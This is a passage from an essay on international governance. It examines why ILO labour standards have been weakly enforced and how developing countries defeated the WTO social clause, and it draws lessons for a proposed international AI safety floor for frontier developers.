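# ILO labour standards and the failed WTO social clause as precedents for an international AI safety floor

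## What are the ILO, the social clause and an AI safety floor?

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is a United Nations agency that has written minimum standards for working life since 1919. Its treaties bind only the states that choose to accept them, and it can do little to a state that accepts one and then breaks it. In the 1990s the United States, some other industrial countries and many trade unions tried to have the World Trade Organization (WTO) enforce the most basic of these standards with trade penalties. Developing countries called the proposed social clause protectionist and defeated it. Supporters of an international minimum standard for the safety of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now face much the same task. They have to persuade each government to impose costs on its own companies without knowing whether other governments will do likewise.

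### The ILO and its conventions

Employers complained about foreign competition long before there was an organisation to deal with it. *Trade, investment and labour* (Zandvliet, 2019) describes a meeting in 1831 at which wool manufacturers from Scotland and the north of England opposed an eleven-hour limit on the working day because it would raise their prices and help their foreign rivals. Charles Hindley, a member of Parliament who favoured the limit, shared their worry but concluded that working conditions were as proper a subject for a treaty as the slave trade.

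Governments signed some treaties of this kind before the First World War. In 1919 they created the ILO, a permanent organisation for drawing up such treaties, as part of the Versailles peace settlement. The Russian Revolution had frightened them, and they wanted to offer workers a credible alternative to Bolshevism. The founders also included Hindley's worry in the preamble to the ILO Constitution, where they called any nation's failure to adopt humane conditions of labour "an obstacle in the way of other nations" that wished to improve their own. Zandvliet describes the founders as ardent free traders who wanted common standards so that markets could stay open.

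Employers and unions vote in the ILO alongside governments. Each of the 187 member states sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual International Labour Conference. Delegates vote as individuals, so a union delegate can vote against a minister from the same country. A new standard needs two-thirds of the votes cast, so governments, which hold half the votes, cannot pass one alone. A standard backed by all the employer and worker delegates could pass with the support of a third of the government delegates.

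The Conference mainly adopts conventions, which are treaties, and recommendations, which are guidance and often fill in the detail of a convention. According to *Summary description of ILO instruments* from ITCILO, the ILO's training centre, a convention binds a state only after the state ratifies it, that is, formally accepts it as binding law. States do not ratify recommendations.

A vote at the ILO Conference commits a government to very little, even if its delegates voted for the convention. The government must put the convention before its parliament, or whichever authority has the power to act, within a year, or eighteen months in exceptional circumstances. If parliament declines, the government's only duty is to report on its law and practice when the ILO asks. When the ILO was founded, Britain proposed that conventions should bind every member as soon as the Conference adopted them,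 but the proposal failed.

Convention No. 193, on work arranged through digital platforms, shows the gap between adopting a convention and ratifying it. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports that the Conference adopted it on 12 June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch immediately urged governments to ratify it. According to the ILO's *Rules of the game* (2019), a convention usually comes into force twelve months after two states have ratified it. On that timetable, No. 193 could not bind any state before June 2027, and after that it would bind only the states that had ratified it.

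States that ratify a convention cannot opt out of the articles they dislike, because the ILO does not accept reservations. Some conventions do have built-in flexibility, such as letting a state exclude certain categories of worker. The ILO's first director, Albert Thomas, defended the ban on reservations in 1927 on commercial grounds. He argued that each state had agreed to bear certain costs because its competitors had agreed to bear them too, and that exceptions for individual states would upset the balance.

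### Core labour standards

By 2019 the ILO had adopted 189 conventions, on everything from dock work to maternity leave. Arguments about trade mostly concern a much shorter list, which the Conference drew up in its 1998 Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work and extended in 2022:

- freedom of association and the right to bargain collectively
- freedom from forced labour
- the abolition of child labour
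- freedom from discrimination at work
- a safe and healthy working environment (added in 2022)

These are the core labour standards. ILO membership alone obliges a country to respect the principles behind them, whether or not it has ratified the matching conventions. But Politakis, in *The recognition of occupational safety and health as a fundamental principle*, concedes that critics may doubt how much the 2022 addition will change workplaces, since the Declaration is soft law, a formal commitment without the force of a treaty.

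None of the five standards sets a wage, so a country can respect them all and still have wages far below those of Germany or Japan. Even the ILO's conventions on minimum wages only require a state to have a system for setting a minimum that suits its level of development, without specifying an amount. Low wages are a large part of many poor countries' advantage in world trade. A global minimum wage would remove that advantage, while a rule against forced labour leaves most of it intact.

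The line is less clear in practice. Workers who can bargain freely will usually bargain for more money, and not everyone has used the ILO's list. ITCILO's *The Social Clause*, a guide for trade unionists, records that when the US Congress wrote worker rights into a tariff scheme for developing countries in 1984, it left out discrimination and added "acceptable conditions of work", including minimum wages and hours. Exporting countries had some reason to wonder whether more demands would follow.

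### The WTO and its penalties

The WTO, which opened in 1995, is where most of the world's governments agree on rules for trade. Each member commits to a maximum tariff for each product. Members often charge less, but one that wants to exceed the maximum has to renegotiate and make up for the concession it is withdrawing (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). Members must also treat one another equally. Under this "most-favoured-nation" rule, a member that cuts a tariff for one member must cut it for all, with limited exceptions. New rules need consensus, so a few members can block them. According to the US government, Brazil and Turkey blocked a decision on digital trade in March 2026 that 164 members supported (USTR, *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference*, 2026). If a member breaks the rules, another can bring a case against it. A government that loses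 and does not change its policy may face retaliation, usually higher tariffs on its exports. The winning country imposes these with the membership's authorisation, because the WTO has no power to do so itself.

The ILO lacked that last step, and unions envied it. It works less well today than it did in the 1990s. The United States has for years refused to let members fill the seats on the WTO's appeal court, the Appellate Body, and in November 2026 it turned down the request for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). A government that loses a case can now block the ruling by appealing to a court that does not function. The South Centre (2026), a research organisation of developing countries, points out that the United States did this itself after losing a case over credits in its Inflation Reduction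 Act.

### The social clause

A social clause is a provision in a trade agreement that makes market access depend on respect for minimum labour standards. Market access means the terms on which a country's goods and services may be sold abroad. A social clause is one form of linkage, the practice of tying trade benefits or penalties to a standard that is not about trade.

A social clause can offer trade benefits in return for labour standards, instead of punishing violations. In 1904 France lowered its tariffs on Italian goods and agreed not to discriminate against Italian migrant workers, and in return Italy committed to enforcing a set of labour laws at home. Zandvliet counts this as the only comprehensive labour treaty to enter into force before the First World War.

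The unions that campaigned for a social clause in the 1990s wanted stronger enforcement than the ILO provided. The ILO could investigate a state and embarrass it, but seldom went further. A state could also stay outside a convention without penalty, whereas very few would give up WTO membership to keep their labour laws unchanged. According to the WTO's summary of the debate, supporters argued that WTO rules would give governments a powerful incentive to improve working conditions. They were vaguer about how the clause would work. ITCILO observed that most proposals only asked for a working group to study the matter. WTO members declined even that in 1996 and left labour standards to the ILO.

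Opponents of the social clause doubted its supporters' motives, and they could cite history. In 1881 an American union federation had demanded that Congress give industry "full protection from the cheap labour of foreign countries". A union member in Ohio might sincerely care about workers in Dhaka and also want fewer of the shirts they make to be sold in America.

### The race to the bottom

The ILO and the social clause both respond to the fear of a race to the bottom, in which states weaken their rules, or fail to raise them, because they worry about losing business to one another. A simple game shows how this could happen even if every government would prefer high standards.

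Suppose two countries, A and B, sell the same shirts to the same buyers, and each chooses high or low labour standards. The payoffs below are invented. A's payoff comes first in each pair, and higher numbers are better.

| | B chooses high | B chooses low |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses high** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A chooses low** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B chooses high standards, A gets 3 by matching them and 4 by undercutting them, since it takes some of B's orders. If B chooses low standards, A gets 1 by choosing high standards and 2 by choosing low. Low is the better choice for A either way, and the same reasoning applies to B. They both choose low and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had chosen high.

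A promise to choose high doesn't change these payoffs, so neither country has a reason to keep it. A binding floor changes them by adding a penalty. Suppose any country with low standards loses 2 points in tariffs on its exports. Undercutting a partner with high standards now yields 4 − 2 = 2, which is worse than the 3 from matching it. Choosing low when the other country also chooses low yields 2 − 2 = 0, which is worse than the 1 from choosing high. High is now the better choice in every case, as it would be with any penalty above 1 point. But the penalty must also apply to countries that never signed, because otherwise a country could undercut the others by staying out.

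Something similar happened in Berne in 1906, at a conference on banning white phosphorus from matches. The chemical was destroying the tissue of the workers who made them, and several countries had already banned it. Few delegates disputed the medical case, but they wanted to know what their competitors would do. Japan, a large producer, did not attend and indicated that it would not ratify. Five other states then refused to sign, and only seven of the fourteen at the conference did.

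The game may be less accurate than it seems. In figures Zandvliet reproduces for eighteen countries, labour laws spread between 1880 and 1913, when trade was becoming much cheaper and there was no ILO to coordinate them. The worst abuses were bad enough that governments acted alone, but competition mattered more once reformers turned to lesser ones. The ILO wrote in 2019 that there was little evidence that countries which ignore labour standards compete any better. The ILO is not neutral on this question, but if it is right, the game's payoff of 4 is too high. Even so, a government may hold back if it believes the payoff is that high.

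The table also assumes that the two countries are alike. If B were much poorer, it might lose so many orders under high standards that it would get 1 when both countries choose high and 2 when both choose low. The floor would then leave B worse off than the race would, and B would have good reason to refuse it unless A offered something in return, as France did with Italy.

### An AI safety floor

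An AI safety floor would be a minimum set of safety duties that every participating state imposes on companies that develop or deploy advanced AI. Any state could require more, just as an ILO convention lets a country protect its workers better than the convention requires. The floor would most burden frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. It might require them to test new models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and to report serious incidents to a public authority within a fixed number of days. It might also require them to guard each model's weights, the file of numbers that a thief could use to run the model. Researchers and governments have proposed various versions of such a floor.

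AI companies could be in the same position as the shirt makers. Testing costs money and can delay a release by weeks or months, and in that time a rival in a country that does not require testing may win the customers. A government that wants every developer to test its models may therefore hesitate to be the first to require it.

One large difference is that harm from AI can cross borders. White phosphorus poisoned workers in the factories that used it, and a foreign government could choose to ignore them. An AI model released without proper testing in one country can help a criminal attack a hospital in another, even if the second country never bought access to the model. In the game, B's choice of low standards now harms A even if the two do not trade.

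Anyone who proposes such a floor still has to answer two questions from the labour case. Would states sign up to it and then fail to enforce it, as they have often done with ILO conventions? And if it were backed by trade penalties, would other countries reject it as disguised protectionism, shielding domestic producers from foreign competition in the name of safety?

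## Why have the ILO's labour standards been weakly enforced?

A government that breaks an ILO convention can expect questions, then public criticism and, very occasionally, an international inquiry. The ILO cannot fine it or restrict its trade. Under the ILO's founding text of 1919, a commission investigating a complaint could name economic measures for other members to take against the offender. The ILO never used this power, and a 1946 amendment removed it.

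### How supervision works

Governments must put each new ILO convention before parliament, and the ILO supervises this duty even before they have accepted the convention. If a government fails to do this, another member can refer the matter to the Governing Body, the ILO's executive board, where governments hold 28 seats and employers and workers hold 14 each. Under the *Constitution of the International Labour Organization* (2021), the Governing Body then reports the failure to the Conference, which is the last step in the procedure.

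A government that ratifies a convention must report to the ILO on how it applies the convention. The ILO's Constitution calls for a report every year, but the ILO now asks for one every three years on the most important conventions and every six on most others. The government must also send copies to the country's main employers' and workers' organisations, so a union can tell the ILO what the report left out.

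The reports go to the Committee of Experts, twenty specialists whom the Governing Body appoints in a personal capacity. The experts send a government a "direct request" when they have a technical question and an "observation" when they see a serious failure, according to *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), an advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. They work mostly from documents and cannot order a government to change its law. Each June, a committee of the Conference, with government, employer and worker members, picks about two dozen of the worst cases and asks the governments to explain themselves in public. A labour minister may dislike the experience but can still take no action afterwards.

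Article 24 of the ILO Constitution allows unions and employers' associations to file a "representation" at any time, alleging that a government is not observing a convention it has ratified. The Governing Body may invite the government to reply. If the government doesn't reply, or its reply is unsatisfactory, the Governing Body may publish the representation and any reply. Unions can also take complaints about violations of trade union rights to the Committee on Freedom of Association, which the Governing Body created in 1951. The committee hears cases even against countries that have not ratified the relevant conventions, but it can only make recommendations.

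The most serious procedure is a complaint under Article 26. Another member that has ratified the same convention can file one, as can any delegate to the Conference, and the Governing Body can also act on its own initiative. In each case, the Governing Body may appoint a commission of inquiry, and every ILO member must give the commission any relevant information it holds. The commission reports its findings, recommends remedies and sets deadlines. The government concerned then has three months to say whether it accepts the recommendations and, if not, whether it will take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, whose decision would be final. No government has ever referred such a dispute to the Court.

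If the government rejects the recommendations, or accepts them and then ignores them, Article 33 lets the Governing Body propose whatever steps it considers "wise and expedient" to make the government comply. The Conference then votes on them. The wording covers almost anything, including sanctions, but the Conference can only ask members to act, and each member decides for itself what to do. The same process would apply even if the government defied a ruling from the International Court of Justice.

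### Three uses of Article 33

The Governing Body had set up fourteen commissions of inquiry by 2023. Three of them led the ILO to invoke Article 33, two over Myanmar and one over Belarus.

Myanmar's army had for years made villagers carry its supplies and build its roads. The ILO's *Forced labour in Myanmar (Burma)* (1998), the report of a commission of inquiry, found that forced labour was widespread and systematic, although the country had ratified the convention against it. In June 2000 the Conference used Article 33 for the first time and gave the government until 30 November to comply. The government did not, and the measures took effect. The ILO asked governments, international organisations and companies, including oil companies and tour operators, to review their dealings with Myanmar so as not to support forced labour, according to IndustriALL, a global union federation. ITUC-Asia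 Pacific's *Why democracy in Myanmar demands an Article 33 Resolution* (2025), a statement from a regional trade union body, reports that sixteen governments, most of them Asian, had voted against the resolution. Russia, China, India and Malaysia still opposed the measures when the Governing Body confirmed them in November.

The review that the ILO resolution called for did not commit governments to act, and few changed their policy at once. The largest material consequence came in 2003, when the United States banned imports from Myanmar. Congress listed the resolution among its reasons, but it acted two months after a pro-government mob attacked the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi's convoy, and it might well have imposed the ban without the ILO.

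The generals rejected the resolution but did not break with the ILO. In 2002 they let it post a liaison officer in Yangon, and in 2007 they agreed that people could bring complaints of forced labour to that officer without being punished. After a nominally civilian government took office, the Conference lifted the measures in stages in 2012 and 2013. It is hard to know how much of the improvement to credit to the ILO, since the whole political system was opening up at the time.

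The ILO took longer to use Article 33 against Belarus. A commission of inquiry had told the government in 2004 to stop interfering with independent trade unions. In November 2022, with several union leaders in prison, the ILO asked Belarus to release them and to let its representatives see their living conditions, but the government ignored the requests, according to Salidarnast (2023), a Belarusian union outlet. On 12 June 2023 the Conference adopted an Article 33 resolution by 301 votes to 54, with 108 abstentions, Salidarnast reported. In it, the Conference demanded that Belarus drop all charges against the union leaders and free them, and called on members to review their relations with the government.

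The Belarusian delegation lobbied against the resolution until the vote, according to *Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya commented on the International Labour Organization resolution* (2023), a statement from the exiled opposition leader's office. The government then did not carry out the recommendations. The Governing Body adopted an action plan in March 2024, and that May the ILO held a round table in Geneva on how to implement the resolution, according to Salidarnast (2024). Many Western governments had already sanctioned Belarus over its rigged 2020 election and its role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so it is difficult to see whether the ILO's request had a separate effect.

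After Myanmar's army seized power again in 2021, a new ILO commission investigated forced labour and freedom of association there. Its report, *Towards Freedom and Dignity in Myanmar* (2023), found that the junta's measures had had "a disastrous impact on the exercise of basic civil liberties". The Conference adopted an Article 33 resolution on 5 June 2025, this time by consensus. APHEDA's *ILO Takes Bold Action Against Myanmar Junta’s Labour and Human Rights Abuses*, an account from an Australian union aid agency, lists Russia, Belarus, Laos and China as opponents, but none forced a vote.

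The 2025 resolution was more specific than its predecessor. Fortify Rights (2025), a human rights group, reports that it asked governments, companies and unions to look at their investments and supply chains, and at the flow of weapons, jet fuel and money to the junta. A day after the resolution, Myanmar's labour ministry called it politically motivated and said it would not affect any business, according to Eleven Myanmar's *Ministry of Labour dismisses impact of ILO resolution on Myanmar businesses* (2025). The ministry was legally correct about businesses, because the resolution did not bind them. Seven weeks later, the US Treasury lifted sanctions on several companies and individuals with links to the junta.

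### The 1998 Declaration and the gaps in ratification

In all three cases, the government had ratified the conventions involved. The ILO could do much less about countries that had not ratified a convention, and in 1998 it tried to reach them by adopting the Declaration that lists the core labour standards. Under the Declaration, every ILO member has duties on these standards, whether or not it has ratified the conventions. WTO members had recently left labour standards to the ILO, which needed to show that it could act on them.

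The ILO's 1998 Declaration on Fundamental Principles and Rights at Work is weaker than it sounds. Michel Hansenne, then director-general, assured members that it would not impose new obligations against their will (Jakovleski, Jerbi and Biersteker, *The ILO's Role in Global Governance*). A country that has not ratified a fundamental convention reports on its efforts each year, and the ILO offers help. Nobody can bring an Article 26 complaint under the Declaration. Governments could therefore support it without expecting it to be enforced against them.

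Developing countries also obtained a safeguard against the Declaration, the ILO's main statement of workers' basic rights, becoming a social clause. It states that "labour standards should not be used for protectionist trade purposes" and that nobody should use the Declaration to question a country's comparative advantage. The 2022 addition of a safe and healthy workplace raised the number of fundamental conventions from eight to ten.

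Ratification of the fundamental conventions is high. Jakovleski et al. put it at over 91 per cent of all possible ratifications of the original eight. All 187 members have ratified the convention on the worst forms of child labour, No. 182. More than 170 have ratified each of the conventions on forced labour, discrimination, equal pay and the minimum working age, and more than 160 have ratified the one on collective bargaining. But fewer than half had ratified either of the two conventions on workplace safety when these became fundamental in 2022.

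Convention No. 87, on freedom of association, has 157 parties, according to Leiden Law Blog's *Right to strike protected by international law*. That is 84 per cent of the ILO's members, but China, India, the United States and Brazil, which together have about two-fifths of the world's people, have not ratified it.

The United States has ratified only two of the ten fundamental ILO conventions, No. 105 on forced labour and No. 182 on the worst forms of child labour. By 2007, Peru had ratified all eight of the original conventions, and Colombia and Panama seven each (United States Council for International Business, *U.S. Ratification of ILO Core Labor Standards*, 2007). During the campaign for a social clause in the mid-1990s, the United States had ratified just one. Developing countries could fairly ask why Washington wanted trade penalties to enforce standards it had mostly declined to accept.

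The United States has a respectable reason to be cautious about ratifying, however. A presidential panel found that five of the eight conventions conflict with federal or state law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Labor Organization (ILO)*. Governments may hesitate to ratify a treaty they expect to have legal force at home, but they can ratify freely if they expect no consequences. So a long list of ratifications doesn't show that a country treats its workers well.

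### Does ratification change practice?

Samwer (2018), in *The effect of ILO conventions on Labor standards*, studied 132 countries from 1981 to 2011. She measured both their labour laws and the conditions workers faced, because a country can change its laws without changing working conditions. She focused on the ILO's shift in 1998 from a large body of conventions towards promoting a few core principles, and found that it brought no overall improvement. She reports that earlier studies also suggested that workers' rights were no better protected despite high ratification.

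Such comparisons have some trouble isolating a treaty's effect. Some governments ratify because they already comply, so nothing changes afterwards. Others ratify to improve their reputation while they are cracking down. Freedom of association is also hard to measure, because a country where unions can speak openly may generate more reports of abuse than one where they cannot. And an average over 132 countries could hide large gains in a few. Still, if ratification usually changed practice much, thirty years of data ought to show some sign of it.

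People who think the ILO is effective tend to argue from individual cases. *The ILO and the impact of labor standards* (Tapiola 2010) presents commissions of inquiry as effective, especially when the ILO keeps working in the country afterwards. Tapiola was a senior ILO official and had reason to think well of its methods, but Myanmar between 2002 and 2012 supports the argument to some extent. Villagers there were better off for having somewhere to take complaints, whatever the generals' motives for agreeing to it.

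Qatar is probably the best recent example. Delegates filed a complaint over forced labour and labour inspection while migrant workers were building the stadiums for the 2022 World Cup. Three years later, Jakovleski and colleagues write, the ILO closed the case after Qatar agreed to a three-year programme of technical cooperation. Qatar later let most migrant workers change jobs without their employer's permission, and it introduced a minimum wage in 2021. The ILO's persuasion was backed by an open complaint, the threat of a commission of inquiry and attention from the world's sports press, and a government without such scrutiny may be harder to persuade.

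Menashe argues in *How International Labor Law Is Actually Enforced* that critics overlook the ILO's ability to get other organisations to enforce its norms. The ILO's authority and expertise limit how far these organisations can depart from its standards when they design their own schemes. In Cambodia, for example, ILO monitors inspected garment factories while the United States used import quotas to reward better conditions. If Menashe is right, researchers who study only what happens after ratification will miss part of the ILO's influence. But even on this view, someone else has to supply the leverage.

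Persuasion also costs money, and the ILO's liaison officers and technical programmes depend on members' contributions. By April 2026, enough members had fallen behind on their payments to cause a financial crisis, according to IndustriALL's *ILO Financial Crisis Workers Rights Under Threat* (2026). Under the ILO Constitution, a member loses its vote for late payment only when it owes at least two full years' contributions, and the Conference can waive that penalty.

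### The right to strike

Supervision also requires someone to say what a convention means, and for decades the ILO had no agreed interpretation of one of its most important conventions.

Convention No. 87 gives unions the right to organise their activities but does not mention strikes. In 1959 the Committee of Experts suggested that a ban on strikes might breach the convention, and by 1992 it had concluded that the right to organise activities included the right to strike. Employers' representatives had disputed this reading since 1989, and they also denied that the experts had authority to interpret the convention.

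In 2012, the dispute over the right to strike stopped the Conference committee from examining any cases. Employers refused to discuss cases that concerned No. 87 or referred to a right to strike, and the two sides could not agree on a list. Governments that might have had to answer for forced labour or child labour also escaped examination that year, though those cases had nothing to do with strikes. The committee resumed examining cases the following year, but it has since left the right to strike out of its conclusions on No. 87. The experts could therefore tell a government that its strike laws broke the convention without the Conference committee taking a position.

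The employers were right that Article 37 of the Constitution gives the interpretation of conventions to the International Court of Justice. The article also allows the ILO to set up its own tribunal for quicker rulings, but the ILO had never done so. It had asked an international court to interpret a convention only once, in a case about women's night work that the Court's predecessor decided in 1932. Employers, workers and governments tried to negotiate instead. In 2015 the government members of the Governing Body declared that freedom of association could not be fully realised without protecting a right to strike, but this did not settle the dispute either.

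In July 2023 the workers' group asked for the question to go to the Court, and the Governing Body agreed that November. On 21 May 2026 the Court held, by ten votes to four, that Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike.

The majority began with the text, reasoning that a strike is an "activity" in the ordinary sense of the word and that the convention exists so that workers can defend their interests, which they often do by striking. The judges then looked at two UN human rights treaties of 1966 that most parties to No. 87 have also joined. One expressly protects the right to strike, and both refer to No. 87. The judges took this overlap as a sign of a common understanding. They also gave "great weight" to what the ILO's supervisory bodies had been telling governments for decades, but only to confirm a conclusion they had already reached.

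The Court's treatment of consent may be the weakest part of this reasoning. The Court declined to find that the parties' practice established their agreement, because some parties to No. 87 had openly rejected the experts' interpretation. CEBRI's *O direito de greve*, a commentary from a Brazilian think tank, names Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland among the dissenters. Yet the Court inferred a common understanding from two other treaties, and it counted Saint Lucia, which had joined neither, as sharing that understanding, partly because it had never objected. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, agrees with the outcome but criticises the Court's handling of state consent. Governments that read the opinion might object more often or be more careful about what they ratify.

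The opinion also leaves room for dispute, because the Court declined to say how far the right to strike extends or what conditions a government may attach to it, such as whether it may forbid nurses to strike or how much notice a union must give. In their original request, the workers also asked whether the Committee of Experts could decide such details, but the Governing Body removed that question before the vote. The opinion is advisory, and the Governing Body was due to discuss in November 2026 what to do with it, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *International Court of Justice advisory opinion recognizes the right to strike* (2026).

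The dispute lasted 37 years after the employers first objected, and 14 years after it stopped the Conference committee's work. The Court took two and a half years to answer the question once it was referred. The ILO had a way to settle the dispute throughout, but the Governing Body had to agree to use it, and half of its members represented the two sides.

### Which explanations hold up?

Deadlock between employers and workers explains why the ILO's conference committee reviewed no country cases in 2012 and why its conclusions have not addressed the right to strike since then. But weak enforcement is much older than this deadlock, so the deadlock cannot be the main reason for it. It also did not protect Belarus or Myanmar, since employers and workers both supported action against them.

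A country that never ratifies Convention No. 87 cannot face an Article 26 complaint under it. This need for consent explains a good deal about weak enforcement in the United States, which has not ratified it, but very little about Belarus, which had, as had Myanmar. Over 91 per cent of possible ratifications of the original eight conventions are now in place, so most violations of them must happen in countries that have agreed to be bound.

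Weak labour inspection matters more for some standards than for others. The ILO has suggested a ratio of one inspector to 40,000 workers for the least developed countries. If those workers were in firms of fifty, an inspector who visited one firm every working day would need more than three years to see them all, and many poor countries fall short even of that ratio. A government with so few inspectors may sincerely want to end child labour and still fail. Technical help might give it more inspectors, but a tariff would not. In Belarus, by contrast, the government's own police arrested the union leaders, and the government could have released them quickly without any more inspectors.

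The remaining explanation is the absence of a material penalty, which fits the Article 33 cases well. Myanmar's labour ministry could tell businesses to carry on as usual because nothing was going to happen to them. Jakovleski et al. report that about 68 per cent of the trade agreements that refer to ILO standards mention the 1998 Declaration, but only 9.2 per cent of agreements mention the fundamental conventions themselves. Governments seem happy to ratify these conventions at the ILO but reluctant to put them in agreements where a partner might be able to retaliate. The United States fits this pattern less well, since it keeps ILO conventions out of its trade agreements partly because it has ratified so few of them.

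A penalty might not have been enough either, because rulers who think that independent trade unions threaten their hold on power will accept heavy losses to suppress them. The European Union withdrew tariff preferences from Belarus in 2007 because it had failed to carry out the same commission's recommendations. The loss affected only a minor part of Belarusian exports, and the government accepted it.

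Governments also have little reason to seek penalties for violations that don't harm their own workers. When Belarus jails a union leader, for example, nobody in France loses a job. Any member that has ratified a convention can file a complaint against another that breaks it, but governments have hardly ever done so. Delegates to the Conference started the inquiries into Greece and Poland that the International Court of Justice cites, and worker delegates did the same over forced labour in Myanmar in the 1990s.

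The ILO's founders would have expected more complaints, because they thought that low standards in one country held back all the others. Perhaps they overestimated the damage to competitors, or perhaps governments felt the damage but saw no point in complaining, since a successful complaint would produce only a critical report on their rival.

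## How did developing countries defeat the social clause at the WTO?

In 1948, governments agreed on a social clause for world trade, and some of the poorer ones were keen on it. Cuba proposed the clause, which became Article 7 of the Havana Charter, the founding treaty of a planned International Trade Organization (ITO). More than fifty countries helped to negotiate the charter.

Article 7 would have obliged each member to take "whatever action may be appropriate and feasible" to eliminate unfair labour conditions, particularly in export industries. The drafters tied fairness to productivity, so a country with old machinery and low output per worker could have kept paying low wages. Zandvliet finds little controversy in the drafting records. Uruguay even wanted an explicit right to protect its industries from goods made under "sub-standard conditions of labour and pay", but the other delegates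 insisted that the ITO approve any retaliation first.

A government with a complaint would have had to try consultation or arbitration before going to the ITO's Executive Board. The Board could then have let that government withdraw trade concessions, but only enough to offset its loss, and either side could have appealed to the full membership. The ITO would have consulted the ILO during this process, although delegates rejected a South African proposal to send all labour complaints to the ILO.

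The US Congress opposed the treaty, which collapsed after the US government announced in 1950 that it would not seek ratification. This left governments with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), an interim deal that allowed them to ban goods made by prisoners but otherwise set no labour standards.

### Proposals in the GATT

Labour standards came up again when Japan applied to join the GATT in the early 1950s. Britain and the United States worried about low Japanese wages, and British textile mills competed directly with Japanese ones. US officials drafted a labour amendment based on Article 7, but in the formal talks the United States argued only that existing rules already covered unfair labour conditions. Japan joined in 1955 without a labour clause.

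Textile importers got a different form of protection in 1961, when GATT members adopted an arrangement that let them restrict textiles from low-wage countries. It lasted until the WTO opened in 1995, and importers then had until 2005 to remove the last quotas. Exporting countries remembered this when Western governments promised not to use a social clause for protection.

In 1979 the United States submitted a two-page paper suggesting a GATT working group on minimum labour standards. Other members replied that the subject was not an "immediate task" or was irrelevant. The United States tried again in 1986, and in 1987 it asked only for a working party to examine whether labour standards and trade were related. It renewed the request in 1990, conceding that "numerous consultations" had produced no consensus (GATT, *Communication from the United States Concerning the Relationship of Internationally-Recognized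 Labour Standards*, 1990).

The European Parliament also favoured a social clause, calling in 1988 for a joint GATT–ILO committee and in 1990 for social clauses in the GATT itself. But the Parliament did not negotiate trade agreements, and the governments that controlled the negotiations were split. France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Denmark supported a social clause, while Germany and Britain were less enthusiastic.

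### Marrakesh, 1994

The Uruguay Round, the negotiation that created the WTO, lasted seven and a half years and involved 125 countries. Shortly before ministers were due to sign the results in Marrakesh in April 1994, the United States and the European Union asked for a line in the final decisions that would let a preparatory committee discuss new subjects for the WTO's agenda. They made clear that labour standards would be one of them.

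India and Mexico objected to the line in small private consultations, and GATT's director-general and the industrial countries suggested that only one or two governments opposed it. When all the delegations met on 17 March, about twenty refused to accept it, according to *Strong Opposition to Work Programme on New Issues* (Raghavan, 1994). Chakravarthi Raghavan edited SUNS, a trade bulletin openly sympathetic to developing countries, and he and his colleagues produced much of the detailed reporting on these talks. The Clinton administration argued that Congress might reject the whole Uruguay Round without some promise on labour. Raghavan found this astonishing because he thought the United States and the European Union had gained most from the Round.

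The dispute was still unresolved when governments met in Marrakesh. The International Confederation of Free Trade Unions (ICFTU), the main international union body, counted at least twenty governments that spoke in favour of discussing a social clause. Another ten were interested but worried about protectionism or doubted that the WTO was the right place, and twenty-two were opposed. The ICFTU's history of its campaign, *The Campaign for Workers’ Rights in International Trade Agreements*, calls the meeting a significant success.

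The chair, Uruguay's foreign minister Sergio Abreu Bonilla, listed every subject that ministers had raised and said that the preparatory committee could discuss suggestions for the agenda. The list had fifteen items, including immigration policy and poverty alleviation, so it committed nobody to anything on labour. SUNS (1995) reported that the committee, which needed consensus for every decision, closed in December 1994 without agreeing to take up any of the new issues.

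### Organising the opposition

Supporters also pursued the social clause at the ILO. Its director-general, Michel Hansenne, suggested ways of linking trade to core labour standards, and an ILO working party debated his suggestions in November 1994. Hansenne hoped to provide "food for thought". India's labour secretary, S. Gopalan, replied that he was a vegetarian and the food was entirely non-vegetarian. Brazil's ambassador, Gilberto Saboia, argued that pressure for a social clause had grown just as developing countries opened their economies and became more competitive.

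Employers also opposed the idea. Raghavan (1994) reported in *Labour* that the American employers' delegate said US business was united against linkage and would keep opposing its own government. New Zealand's government called it unacceptable to enforce labour standards through trade. According to De Meyer (2000), in *ILO fundamental principles and rights at work in Asia Pacific*, the working party agreed that month to stop pursuing trade sanctions.

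In January 1995 more than eighty countries attended a meeting in New Delhi of labour ministers from non-aligned and other developing countries. The ministers expressed "deep concern" about attempts to impose a social clause and agreed to oppose linking trade to labour standards in every international forum, although they might have been the clause's best allies in their governments because it promised to give labour issues more weight. India's prime minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told them that India was committed to improving labour standards in line with ILO norms but did not want trade policy used to enforce them. SUNS's *Labour* (1995) reported that Indonesia's President Soeharto urged them to adopt a common programme.

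India Environment Portal's commentary *Socio political riddle* (1995) called this new firmness puzzling, because the same governments had meekly accepted Uruguay Round rules on intellectual property, agriculture and services. It suggested that they now felt more threatened, because a social clause could expose any of their exports to restrictions.

Seven labour ministers from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) reaffirmed the New Delhi position in Bangkok in April 1996. They wanted governments to discuss labour standards in the ILO, which they called the most competent body, and not in trade forums. But they also wanted the ILO to be less demanding. In their communiqué, they called many ILO conventions outdated and urged the organisation to review them, including the seven it considered fundamental (ASEAN, 1996). They asked it to be more flexible in the meantime towards countries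 that had ratified the conventions. Several of these governments probably preferred the ILO at least partly because it could not punish them.

### What the unions and the United States wanted

The ICFTU, whose member unions represented 124 million workers in 136 countries and territories, published a detailed plan for the WTO's first ministerial conference, in Singapore in December 1996. It wanted the WTO to enforce seven ILO conventions, but only after a long procedure in which ILO experts did the investigating. The plan appears in ICFTU's *The Relationship between Workers’ Rights and Trade* (1996):

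1. ILO experts would review each WTO member's labour standards at regular intervals, or after a well-founded complaint, and recommend remedies for any problems.
2. The government concerned would discuss how to put things right, and the experts would check its progress perhaps two years later.
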